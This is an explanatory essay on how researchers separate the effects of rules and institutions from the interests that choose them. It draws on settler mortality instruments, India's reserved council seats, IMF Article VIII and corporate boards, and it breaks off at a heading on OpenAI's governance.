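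In England as North and Weingast describe it, the rules were fairly hard for a king to break, change or get around. If he broke them he risked his throne, and he couldn't change them without Parliament. He would also have struggled to get around them, because he had little income that Parliament didn't control. In the South after the Civil War, the Reconstruction amendments were hard to repeal but easy to get around once federal troops had left.

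How hard it is for a rule's makers to escape it depends on other people, who have to notice the breach, want to stop it and be able to act together. A parliament full of lenders will punish a default, but one full of taxpayers might welcome it. People's willingness to enforce a rule can also change over the years, sometimes because of the rule itself.

The penalty for breaking a rule has to be large enough to deter its makers when they are most tempted to break it. A king who repays his debts in peacetime may not need the money, so his repayment is little evidence that Parliament binds him. Wars are a better test. England was at war with France for most of the period from 1689 to 1713, and North and Weingast report that the new methods of borrowing virtually eliminated the demands on people's wealth that unexpected wars had usually brought.

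## How can the effect of a rule be separated from the interests behind it?

England after 1688 is a single case, and peace and cheaper credit could explain much of what happened to its interest rates. Comparing many countries doesn't solve the problem by itself, because countries choose their rules, and the reasons for their choice may also affect the outcome. Researchers therefore look for differences in rules that arose independently of those reasons, as they would if a lottery had assigned the rules. They have looked for such differences using tropical diseases, the dates of constitutions and the serial numbers of Indian village councils, and some have created them in a laboratory.

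### Changing the rule but not the people

Suppose a government wants to know whether safety committees prevent accidents in factories. Careful managers are more likely to set up committees, so simply comparing factories that have committees with those that don't would be misleading. Instead, the government offers free help with setting up a committee to half the factories, chosen by lottery. Of the factories that win, 60% set up a committee, compared with 20% of the others. A year later, 16% of the winners and 20% of the others have had an accident.

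Because of the lottery, the two groups of managers were equally careful on average, so the offer itself reduced the accident rate by 4 percentage points. It also raised the share of factories with a committee by 40 points. If the committees account for the whole reduction, a committee lowers a factory's risk by 4/40, or 10 percentage points, at least in factories that the offer persuaded to set one up.

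The offer is an instrument, something outside the managers' control that shifts the rule and so reveals its effect. If Z is the offer, S is having a committee and Y is having an accident, the estimate is:

effect of S on Y = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, S)

Acemoglu (2005), in *Constitutions, Politics, and Economics*, sets out two conditions that an instrument must meet. It must be relevant, meaning that it shifts the rule. It must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, meaning that it has no connection with the outcome except through the rule.

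If the government's helpers also taught fire drills, the exclusion restriction would fail, and researchers would attribute the drills' effects to the committees. Researchers can check relevance in their data, but Acemoglu describes exclusion as essentially untestable, so they need a convincing theory of why it should hold.

An instrument can also be relevant but weak. If the offer had raised the share of factories with committees from 20% to only 22%, the government would divide the difference in accidents by 2 percentage points instead of 40. A chance difference of 1 point in accidents would then look like an effect of 50 points.

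### Malaria as an instrument

The best-known use of an instrument to study institutions is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), in which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson asked whether secure property rights make countries richer. Rich countries may simply be able to afford better institutions, so the researchers looked for something that had influenced institutions long ago and now affected income only through them.

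"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses the death rates of Europeans in the colonies to separate the effect of institutions from the interests behind them. Where Europeans could survive, they settled in large numbers and demanded the rights they were used to. Where many died of malaria and yellow fever, colonial powers tended to set up small, authoritarian governments to extract wealth, and later rulers often kept those arrangements. Europeans knew about the risks. In 1785 a British committee considered sending convicts to an island up the Gambia River but judged the death rate too high even for convicts, and the government eventually sent them to Australia.

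The sample was 64 former colonies. People of European descent made up on average 32% of the population in 1900 in the healthiest quarter and 0.5% in the deadliest. Acemoglu and colleagues measured institutions by a consulting firm's scores, from 0 to 10, for how safe investors' property was from seizure between 1985 and 1995. Death rates from a century or more earlier accounted for 27% of the variation in these scores.

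In an ordinary regression, each extra point on the scale went with about 1.7 times the income per person (an increase of 0.52 in its logarithm). With death rates as the instrument, the estimate rose to about 2.6 times (0.94 in the logarithm, with a standard error of 0.16). Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8. On the larger estimate, institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold, compared with an actual gap of more than elevenfold between the two countries.

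The estimate went up, which is odd. If wealth improves institutions, ordinary regression should exaggerate their effect, and a good instrument should give a lower estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the increase to measurement error, since a crude score for institutions makes their effect look smaller than it is. That is plausible, but the estimate would also go up if early death rates were linked to poverty through something other than institutions.

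Diseases such as malaria might keep a country poor whatever its institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that adults who grew up with these diseases had largely become immune. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain, while British troops in the same places died at rates of 70 to 170. Their estimate of the effect of institutions also changed little when they controlled for present-day malaria, climate, religion and the identity of the colonial power.

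### Did the settlers bring their rules or their schooling?

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, raised a harder objection. Europeans who settled in a colony brought their education and know-how as well as their laws. Settler mortality is more closely correlated with years of schooling in 2000 (−0.73) than with the score for property protection (−0.51). When Glaeser and colleagues used instruments of this kind to compare the two explanations, schooling had a statistically significant effect on income and limits on rulers' power did not. They interpreted this result cautiously, since settlers brought many other things as well.

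This objection matters here because settler mortality affected who lived in a country as well as which rules it had. The lottery in the factory example, by contrast, changes which factories have committees but leaves the same managers in charge. Australia's early settlers, many of them former convicts, demanded jury trials and elected representatives, and the British government resisted before giving way. A healthy climate therefore gave Australia both the rules and a population that wanted them. Even if the exclusion restriction held for everything else, researchers could not use the instrument to tell how those rules would have worked among people who didn't want them.

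Glaeser and colleagues also object to the scores because they record how rulers behaved rather than the rules they were under. In 1984 the Soviet Union was among the ten countries with the lowest risk of expropriation, and Iran's score rose from 1 to 9 between 1982 and 1997 without any obvious new limits on its leaders. A dictator who could seize a factory but chooses not to may score as well as a president whom the courts would stop. If the scores measure conduct, we can learn little about rules from their correlation with wealth.

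The two sides interpret the example of North and South Korea differently. Acemoglu and colleagues cite it as obvious evidence that institutions matter, since the North stagnated under central planning while the South prospered with private property. Glaeser and colleagues point out that both were dictatorships until 1980. On a seven-point scale of limits on the executive, the North averaged 1.71 and the South 2.16. By 1980 the South's income per person was about twice the North's ($1,589 against $768), and it became a democracy only after that. Glaeser and colleagues attribute the South's growth to the choices of its dictators.

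Part of this disagreement is about what the word "institution" means. Private property in South Korea was a set of rules with some means of enforcement, so it counts as an institution in the ordinary sense, even though a dictator could have abolished it. Glaeser and colleagues reserve the term for durable constraints, including constraints on the government. South Korea is good evidence that economic rules matter, but not that a country must restrain its rulers before it can grow.

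The order of events also favours education. Glaeser and colleagues found that, over five-year periods, countries with more schooling went on to improve their political institutions on three of four measures, while better institutions did not predict more schooling. They don't conclude that institutions are unimportant, and their recommendation to study specific laws and procedures that a government could change seems sound.

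### How reliable are the death rates?

Albouy (2012), in a comment on the paper in the same journal, challenged the mortality figures. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a figure from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues took the other 36 from places they thought had similar diseases.

Some of the borrowing is hard to defend. Three death rates, all from French campaigns in western Mali, stand in for seven countries, including Uganda and Angola. The rate for Mali itself comes from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of an expedition in two months. Multiplying this by six gives 2,940 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year, which assumes a new soldier replaces each one who dies. The rates for 16 Latin American countries come from the deaths of 19 bishops, scaled up by a factor of 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers in Mexico.

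Albouy also objects that the figures mix soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter. The campaign figures come more often from countries that are now poor and have insecure property rights, which would make the link between mortality and bad institutions look stronger than it was. When Albouy dropped the borrowed figures and allowed for the type of source, the estimated effect of mortality on property protection shrank from −0.61 to −0.35 (standard error 0.22). That is no longer clearly different from zero, so the instrument may be too weak to use. The range of plausible values for the effect of institutions on income was often infinite.

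Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) reply in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* that Albouy discards almost 60% of the sample, although doctors, armies and life insurers had recorded plenty about where Europeans died. They also say that he misclassifies at least ten cases, and that soldiers on most colonial campaigns did much the same things as other soldiers. Their most useful step is to cap every death rate at 250 per 1,000, the maximum that a leading authority of the 1840s gave for the unhealthiest places. Hardly anyone would settle where a quarter of newcomers died each year, so it shouldn't matter whether the true rate was 400 or 2,940. Their result holds even in Albouy's smallest samples if they either apply the cap or leave out Gambia, an extreme case.

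Albouy calls the cap ad hoc and says it removes much of the variation within Africa. Acemoglu and colleagues proposed it partly in response to an earlier draft of his criticism, but their reason for it is sensible. The dispute is over how precise the death rates are, not whether West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand. The estimate of 0.94 probably deserves a much wider margin of error than Acemoglu and colleagues gave it. More accurate death rates would not resolve the objection about schooling, though.

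The three authors won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. The blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) relays an economist's view that many in the profession still distrust the data and the strength of the instrument. This account is second-hand, and the blogger adds that such problems don't make the theory wrong, since the data could also fit other theories.

### Comparing constitutions

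Settler mortality could at best reveal the effect of a cluster of institutions, including courts, property law and limits on government. Someone writing a constitution needs to know what a particular rule does. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini tried to find out in *The Economic Effects of Constitutions* (2003). They wanted to know, for example, what would happen to Britain's welfare state if the country adopted proportional representation (PR).

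One study compared democracies using four methods: ordinary regression, matching each country with similar ones, instrumental variables, and a statistical correction for selection. The results were broadly consistent across methods. Governments were smaller in presidential systems than in parliamentary ones, and smaller under majoritarian elections than under proportional representation. Majoritarian countries also seemed to spend less on welfare and run smaller deficits. In parliamentary systems, spending that rose in a recession tended not to fall again in the next boom.

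Acemoglu admired the book but doubted that it had identified causes, since people choose constitutions, like policies, for the results they expect. He imagined countries where a rich elite opposes redistribution and prefers a presidential system to a parliamentary one. Countries with a strong elite get both a president and low spending. If the elite stays strong, the two will go together for decades, even if having a president doesn't affect spending. Matching similar countries doesn't help unless researchers can measure the strength of the elite.

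Without knowing why countries chose their electoral rules, we can't tell whether a simple comparison of countries with and without proportional representation (PR) overstates or understates its effect on government spending. Acemoglu cites the political scientist Stein Rokkan, who thought, much as Boix did later, that old elites adopted PR to keep socialists from winning a majority. If so, PR countries would tend to have strong elites who held spending down, and the comparison would understate how much PR increases it. But if Cusack, Iversen and Soskice are right, PR countries already had employers and unions who wanted things like unemployment pay. These countries might have spent more under any electoral system, and the comparison would overstate the effect of PR.

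Persson and Tabellini's instruments were the period in which a country adopted its constitution, its distance from the equator, and how many of its people spoke English or another European language. Using the dates is reasonable, since constitutions follow fashions, but Acemoglu found that the dates alone barely predicted which system a country had. When he used only the dates, the estimated effect of a presidential system on government spending shrank from −8.65 percentage points of national income to −2.01, with a standard error of 5.11. This result is consistent with both no effect and the original estimate.

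So nearly everything depended on latitude and language, and Acemoglu thinks neither can satisfy the exclusion restriction. Other economists had used them as instruments for the general quality of a country's institutions. If they do affect that quality, they influence spending through courts, property rights and much else, not only through the choice between a president and a parliament. For the same reason, his own work on settler mortality can't isolate the effect of any single rule either.

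### A lottery for village leaders

Governments occasionally assign rules at random, which removes most of these difficulties. An amendment to India's constitution required states to reserve a third of village council chief positions for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages and decides how to spend public money on things like wells and roads. Officials listed the councils in each district by an old serial number and reserved every third one, with separate lists for positions already set aside for disadvantaged castes and tribes. At the next election they reserved a different third.

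Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, surveyed 265 councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and the other in Rajasthan. Councils were reserved for women chiefs by serial number, which has nothing to do with what villagers want, so reserved and unreserved councils should have differed only by chance before the reservations. Women were chiefs of every reserved council, but of only 6.5% of unreserved councils in West Bengal and 1.7% in Rajasthan.

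To find out what men and women wanted, Chattopadhyay and Duflo looked at the requests they brought to the council.

| | Women's requests, compared with men's | Spending in reserved councils, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | More about drinking water, more about roads | More on drinking water, more on roads |
| Rajasthan | More about drinking water, fewer about roads | More on drinking water, less on roads |

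The result for roads is the most persuasive, because spending followed what local women asked for. If women chiefs had just been better at getting things built, or if the state had given reserved councils extra money, road spending should have risen in both places. Chattopadhyay and Duflo also checked whether the chiefs' inexperience, poorer backgrounds or lower chances of re-election could explain the pattern, and found no evidence that they did.

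The rule might have had no effect. The chief has no veto, and the council decides by majority vote. In a standard model of elections, any chief who wants to win has to offer what the typical voter wants, so it shouldn't matter who holds the office. One term under a woman also did not make voters willing to elect women without the rule. In the Rajasthan sample, no woman who had won a reserved position won an unreserved one at the next election. Without the rule, these villages would nearly always have had a male chief and would have spent their money differently.

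This is very clear evidence against strong endogeneity, but the rule worked through interests rather than by overriding them. It gave an office to someone with different interests, who then pursued them. A rule about who decides can greatly affect conduct without forbidding or requiring any particular decision.

Parliament imposed the reservations on the villages, whereas most disputed institutions are ones that somebody chose for themselves. A village that had voted to reserve its chief's position for a woman might have treated her differently.

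### Does it matter who chose the rule?

People may follow rules more willingly if they had a say in them. The economist Pranab Bardhan found that farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had helped to write. But this could be a selection effect, since farmers who manage to agree on rules may be more cooperative anyway.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to separate a rule's effect from the interests behind it. They put people into groups of four and had them play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would gain if they cooperated. The players then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a partner who cooperated. The experimenters presented the fine as a change in the payoffs, without using the word "fine".

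| A player's choice | Points if the partner cooperates | Points if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. With it, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting if the partner cooperates, but 30 points fewer if the partner defects. So players who care only about points should cooperate only if they think the partner is at least 30/32, or about 94%, likely to do the same.

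After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote didn't count, the computer also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The players learned whether they had the fine and whether their vote or the computer had decided this, and then played ten more rounds. Some groups therefore had a fine they had chosen, while others had the same fine by chance.

Comparing those groups directly would still be misleading, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like the idea. Suppose that half of all players vote for it, but that they make up three-quarters of the players in groups that choose it. These cooperation rates are invented:

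| | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Players who voted for the fine | 60% cooperate | 50% cooperate |
| Players who voted against it | 30% cooperate | 30% cooperate |
| All players | 52.5% | 40% |

Having a choice accounts for only 5 of the 12.5 percentage points between the columns, and selection accounts for the other 7.5. If supporters made up half of the players in both columns, the figures would be 45% and 40%. To account for selection, Dal Bó and colleagues compared players who had voted the same way, and found that the fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

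They also report that this was not because the vote gave players information about the rest of their group. One possible explanation they offer is that choosing the fine together makes cooperation the obvious thing to expect. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, fits this explanation. It reweights the different types of voter, much as in the example above, and confirms the effect in the 2010 data. But it finds no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps choosing a rule helps mainly when each person's willingness to follow it depends on what others will do, as with Levinson's protesters, but two experiments are not enough to be sure.

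If the finding holds more widely, a chosen rule and an imposed rule are different treatments, even when the wording is identical. Suppose safety committees reduce a factory's accident risk by 10 percentage points when the government imposes them and by 14 when the staff choose them. An experiment that assigned committees at random would find the 10-point reduction. That is the right figure for a government considering whether to make committees compulsory, but it understates the effect of committees that staff choose. A study of factories that had chosen their own committees would overstate the effect of compulsory ones.

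This complicates the usual view of endogeneity, which treats people's choice of a rule as a nuisance to remove from the data. Random assignment removes the selection effect, but it may also remove part of the rule's real effect. The players in the experiment voted on a fine that they themselves would have to pay, so the results may not carry over to a rule that founders choose and other people later have to live under.

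### When causes run both ways

Przeworski has long argued that this search starts from a badly posed question, and he restated the argument in *Institutions, development, and causality* (2025). Economists who study institutions hold that they are both the "primary" cause of development and endogenous. But nothing can be primary, he says, if the causes run in both directions. In his earlier paper, he noted that these economists tell much the same history as Marxists do. In both versions, climate, soil and population shape a colony's institutions, which then help to preserve the conditions that produced them. The economists call the institutions fundamental, while the Marxists give that role to the material conditions, and one can't tell from the history which is right.

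Researchers can measure how much institutions and wealth affect each other, even though calling either one "primary" adds nothing. Suppose every extra point of institutional quality adds half a point to a country's wealth, and every extra point of wealth adds half a point to institutional quality. If something from outside improves institutions by 1 point, wealth rises by 0.5, which improves institutions by another 0.25, which raises wealth by another 0.125, and so on. In the end, institutions have improved by about 1.33 points and wealth has risen by about 0.67.

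Despite the feedback, dividing 0.67 by 1.33 gives the effect of institutions on wealth, 0.5. This is the same calculation as in the factory lottery. Finding the effect of wealth on institutions would require an outside change that began with wealth, such as the discovery of oil, and affected institutions only through wealth. Przeworski accepts in the earlier paper that identifying these reciprocal effects is the most that researchers can hope for.

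He also argued in 2025 that the causal structure, and the institutions that matter, may differ from one context to another. If so, even a perfectly measured effect may not apply elsewhere. In India, the same reservation for women led to more spending on roads in one district and less in the other. Nobody could have predicted this from the rule's text without knowing what the women in each district wanted.

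## Do treaties and company boards change conduct, or attract those who would behave that way anyway?

Governments decide which treaties to sign, and companies mostly design their own boards, whereas India's villages could not choose their rule. If those who adopt a rule then behave well, the rule may have changed their conduct (constraint), or it may have attracted those who would have acted that way anyway (screening).

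A rule can both change conduct and attract those who would behave that way anyway. Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it record their speed. Drivers who accept have 4 accidents per 100 a year, and drivers who refuse have 10. If those who accepted would have had 5 without the recorder, constraint (the recorder's effect on their driving) accounts for 1 of the 6-accident difference, and screening (the difference in who accepted) accounts for the other 5. The insurer gains even from screening, because it learns which drivers are careful. A government that made recorders compulsory would gain only from constraint, and it couldn't assume that careless drivers would respond as careful ones had.

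### Keeping easy promises

States mostly keep their treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that treaties need little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and they preferred discussion and practical help to punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion about enforcement, because states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

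They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can't learn much by counting mistakes.

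Downs and colleagues describe how demanding a treaty is by its "depth", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, and its emissions are already falling by 4 units a year. It signs a treaty that limits it to 78 units in five years' time, and it complies fully by emitting 77. The treaty's depth is 22 units if measured against emissions at the time of signing, but only 2 if measured against the existing trend, which would have brought emissions down to 80 anyway. Downs and colleagues allow either baseline and admit that both are crude.

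Deeper treaties should need more enforcement, because they make cheating more tempting. In a model where two countries start with tariffs of 100%, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. So states that can't or won't punish each other will tend to sign shallow treaties, and will then comply with them without any punishment.

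Several well-known treaties seem to have required little change in behaviour. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required such cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and several countries broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

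But the treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic warheads by 40% around the end of the Cold War was deep and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that it was shallower than it looks, since the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing. They may be right, but judging a treaty's depth depends heavily on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Their argument about compliance rates doesn't need such a guess, because we would expect a high rate whether treaties constrain states strongly or hardly at all.

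Their argument is also consistent with states binding themselves. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to punish violations. Under the old trade rules, an accused country could veto a ruling against it, and members had authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Governments chose that arrangement because they wanted to be able to rely on each other's promises, much as the ruler who needed a loan could gain from a parliament able to punish him.

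### A promise not to restrict payments

The most detailed dispute over whether treaties constrain governments or screen them concerns Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept it promise to let people obtain foreign currency for current payments, such as imports or interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF doesn't directly reward it. A government that is running out of foreign currency may still want to restrict payments.

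Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, using a logit model to compare those with similar reserves, growth, trade conditions, use of IMF credit and time since their last restrictions. Signing Article VIII lowered the estimated probability of restrictions from 87% to 69% for an otherwise identical country. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons thinks signatories avoid restrictions because investors would trust them less if they broke a public promise.

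Simmons (2000) knew that governments don't accept the IMF's Article VIII at random, but saw no obvious instrument to correct for it. von Stein (2005, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*) reanalysed the same data and found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. The share with restrictions on current-account payments fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signature. With the measured economic conditions held constant, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The IMF generally urged governments to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

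If a new government believes in open markets, it may lift restrictions for that reason and sign a few years later. Nobody can measure that belief directly, so ordinary regression may give the treaty credit for it. Von Stein's model has an equation for each decision:

signing: z = wγ + μ

restricting: y = xβ + ε

Von Stein modelled whether a country signs the treaty and whether it restricts payments, using measured facts such as reserves and growth. If an unmeasured factor, such as a belief in open markets, makes a country both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the unmeasured influences on the two decisions will be negatively correlated. Von Stein estimated the equation for restrictions separately for signatories and non-signatories. The correlation was −0.53 among signatories and −0.34 among non-signatories, but the latter was not clearly different from zero.

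After this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She calculated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate, depending on the year, and concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. A signature could still be useful to investors, because a government that didn't believe in open markets would find it hard to qualify.

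### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that screening is not evidence against constraint. If breaking a treaty harms a government, mostly governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the prospect of that harm may still restrain them when circumstances change. They add that a government may lift restrictions early because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the improvement before signature. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, because countries that would eventually sign had fewer restrictions than those that never did, even long before signature. Signatories also became more likely to restrict payments after the year they signed, and a government trying to build a reputation would be unlikely to relax its efforts as soon as it had signed.

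The statistical objections are more damaging. One variable in the signing equation equalled 1 only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted their status perfectly. The kind of model von Stein used has no valid solution in that case. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model assuming no hidden selection. The estimate for the first year rose only from about 13 points to 16, while Simmons's method gave 26. Most of the difference therefore came from other choices, chiefly how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions. This weakens von Stein's claim about selection, but it also shows the original estimate was fragile.

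Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed. They divided the data into six-year periods and looked at 66 countries that signed in the fifth year of a period. From 1,634 possible comparisons, they found close matches for 42 to 47 of these signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. The pairs had equally frequent restrictions in the first four years and were similar in many other ways, including whether they let capital move freely and whether they belonged to the world trade system, two signs of a government's commitment to open markets. They estimated that signing reduced restrictions by 17.7 points in the same year (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the next (3.9 to 43.1). The second interval includes both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27.

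The matched countries were unusual among signatories. In one matched sample, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% before signature, so most of these countries still had them. Since the IMF seldom let a country sign while it had restrictions, many must have lifted theirs around the time they signed. Matching on the previous four years can't distinguish countries that lifted restrictions in order to sign from those that signed because a new finance minister had just lifted them.

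A later reanalysis supports both sides. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, by Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), modelled signing and restricting together, as von Stein had, but made looser assumptions about how their unmeasured causes were related. Signing made signatories 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, an effect that lasted about ten years, and would have made non-signatories 10.5 points less likely. Braumoeller and colleagues interpret the first figure as constraint, and the difference between the two as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more.

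Their method also assumes that the number of other countries that have signed, worldwide and in the same region, affects a government's restrictions only by making that government more likely to sign. This is hard to accept, because Simmons had found that countries were much more likely to restrict payments if their neighbours did. A country surrounded by signatories may keep its payments open to compete with them, whether or not it signs.

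| | How it allows for selection | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for measured conditions | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| von Stein | Models unmeasured causes | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models unmeasured causes more flexibly | 6 points for signatories, lasting about ten years |

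These four figures don't all measure quite the same thing, since some count years from the last restrictions and others from signature, but all are well below the simple difference between signatories and other countries. By von Stein's count, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the years observed and other countries in 76%, a gap of 50 points. Article VIII probably restrained some governments, but crediting it with the whole gap would overstate its effect about twofold by the largest of these estimates and eightfold by the smallest.

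### Do companies get the owners that suit them?

Economists have had a similar argument about companies. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means warned that when thousands of people each own a few shares, nobody has much reason to supervise the managers. If an owner of 1% of a company spends a month checking on its managers and adds $100,000 to its value, she gains only $1,000. If they were right, companies with many small shareholders should be less profitable than those with a few large ones.

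In *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, Demsetz and Lehn (1985) studied 511 large American companies. The five largest shareholders owned about 25% of a company on average, but their combined share ranged from 1% to 87%. They argued that there were good reasons for this variation. Buying a large share of a huge company is expensive and risky, so bigger companies should have more scattered owners. Where prices and technology change quickly, managers' performance is harder to judge, so close supervision by owners is more useful. Regulators already do some of the supervising at banks and utilities, so owners there have less need to. Some people also want to control a newspaper or a sports team for reasons other than money.

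One study found that a company's size, unstable profits, regulation, and being in sport or the media all helped to explain its ownership. It found no significant relationship between concentrated ownership and profit. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), in *Ownership structure and corporate performance*, explain that the earlier study treated ownership as chosen. That study used other facts about each company as instruments for its ownership, though some of them, such as size and unstable profits, could easily affect profit directly.

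Demsetz and Villalonga repeated the 1985 study with 223 of the original companies. They measured the managers' shares separately from those of the five largest shareholders, and again found no significant effect on performance. They also found that most of the other studies reporting an effect had treated ownership as given. Background work for the 1985 study had found that performance affected ownership but not the reverse.

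### Two ways to find nothing

It would be natural to conclude that it doesn't matter who owns a company. Demsetz and Villalonga conclude instead that companies tend to end up with the owners that suit them. The same reasoning applies to boards, as an invented example shows. Three companies each have nine directors. The best number of independent directors (people with no other ties to the company) is three for a water company, five for a supermarket and seven for a drug company. If a company has d directors too many or too few, its profit is:

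profit = 10% − 0.5d² percentage points

Each company has chosen its best board, so all three make 10%. A new law then requires everyone to have seven independent directors.

| | Independent directors before the law | Profit before | Profit after, if boards matter | Profit after, if boards do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water company | 3 | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Supermarket | 5 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
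| Drug company | 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Before the law, a researcher would find no relationship between boards and profit, and could not tell whether boards matter a great deal or not at all. Shareholders who already have the right board can conclude from this null result that they can't easily improve on it, but the result would badly mislead a government considering imposing the same kind of board on every company.

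This explanation relies on companies choosing well. Demsetz and Villalonga argue that a clearly bad ownership structure would not last for decades, because somebody would profit by changing it. That is plausible for shares, which people can trade every day, but less obvious for boards, because the chief executive often has a say in who supervises him.

### Boards that bargain with the boss

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, model the relationship between a board and its chief executive as a bargain. Nobody knows at first how able a new chief executive is, and the directors learn from the company's results. If the results are good, he becomes hard to replace and can bargain for higher pay or for friendlier directors, who will supervise him less closely. If the results are poor, he has little to bargain with, and the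 board is likely to become more independent or dismiss him.

So boards in this model should become less independent the longer a chief executive stays, since those who survive have mostly done well. A successful chief executive uses his de facto power to get a board that is less willing to use its de jure power over him, so supervision is weakest over the chief executives who are most able to resist it. The board still affects what happens, because a more independent one is more likely to discover that a chief executive isn't up to the job.

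If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, a simple comparison could make independent directors look harmful. Suppose every company's profit this year is 4% plus half of last year's profit, whatever board it has:

| | Profit last year | Independent directors this year | Profit this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful company | 16% | 3 of 9 | 12% |
| Struggling company | 4% | 7 of 9 | 6% |

The company with more independent directors makes half as much profit, but only because poor results last year led it to appoint new directors and also lowered this year's profit. Once we allow for last year's profit, the difference between the boards accounts for none of the difference in profit this year.

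Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) found something like this in real companies. In *Endogeneity and the dynamics of internal corporate governance*, they followed about 6,000 American companies from 1991 to 2003. In simplified form, their model is:

profit this year = a + r × (past profit) + b × (board this year) + c + e

Here b is the effect of the board, c is the company's lasting but unmeasured features, such as its culture, and e is chance. Looking at changes from one year to the next removes c, since it stays the same. They then used older figures for boards and profits as instruments for the recent ones. Once they allowed for past performance in this way, the apparent links between performance and the size or independence of the board disappeared.

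That result is good evidence against reading the simple correlations as effects. It is weaker evidence that boards have no effect. Most boards change slowly, so past figures may be weak instruments and the method could miss a modest effect. Even a precise estimate of zero would not show whether boards do nothing or companies already have the boards that suit them.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need changes that companies didn't choose. Demsetz and Lehn mention a few in a footnote. Walt Disney had kept many of his company's films off television, which the financial world attributed to his personal preferences. Shortly after he died, the company's shares rose by 25%. Shares in two other companies rose by 42% and 22% after their dominant owners died. Three hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and investors may have been reacting to other news. But the cases suggest that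 who controls a company can matter a good deal, even though the same study found no general link between ownership and profit.

Profit is also only one measure of conduct. A board might stop a company from selling a dangerous drug or AI model, which would lose the company some sales but spare it a lawsuit. If the two effects cancelled out, average profits would be the same with or without the board, but customers would be safer with it.

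## Whose interests shaped OpenAI's structure, and when did the structure matter?

Researchers who study company boards can rarely find out why a company has the board it has. OpenAI is an exception because one of its founders, Elon Musk, sued the others, and in 2026 the trial brought their emails, text messages and a private journal into open court. OpenAI has also changed its structure several times, so researchers can compare what people wanted from each change with what they got. Each side publicised the documents that helped it, so the record is not neutral.

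### A charity in 2015

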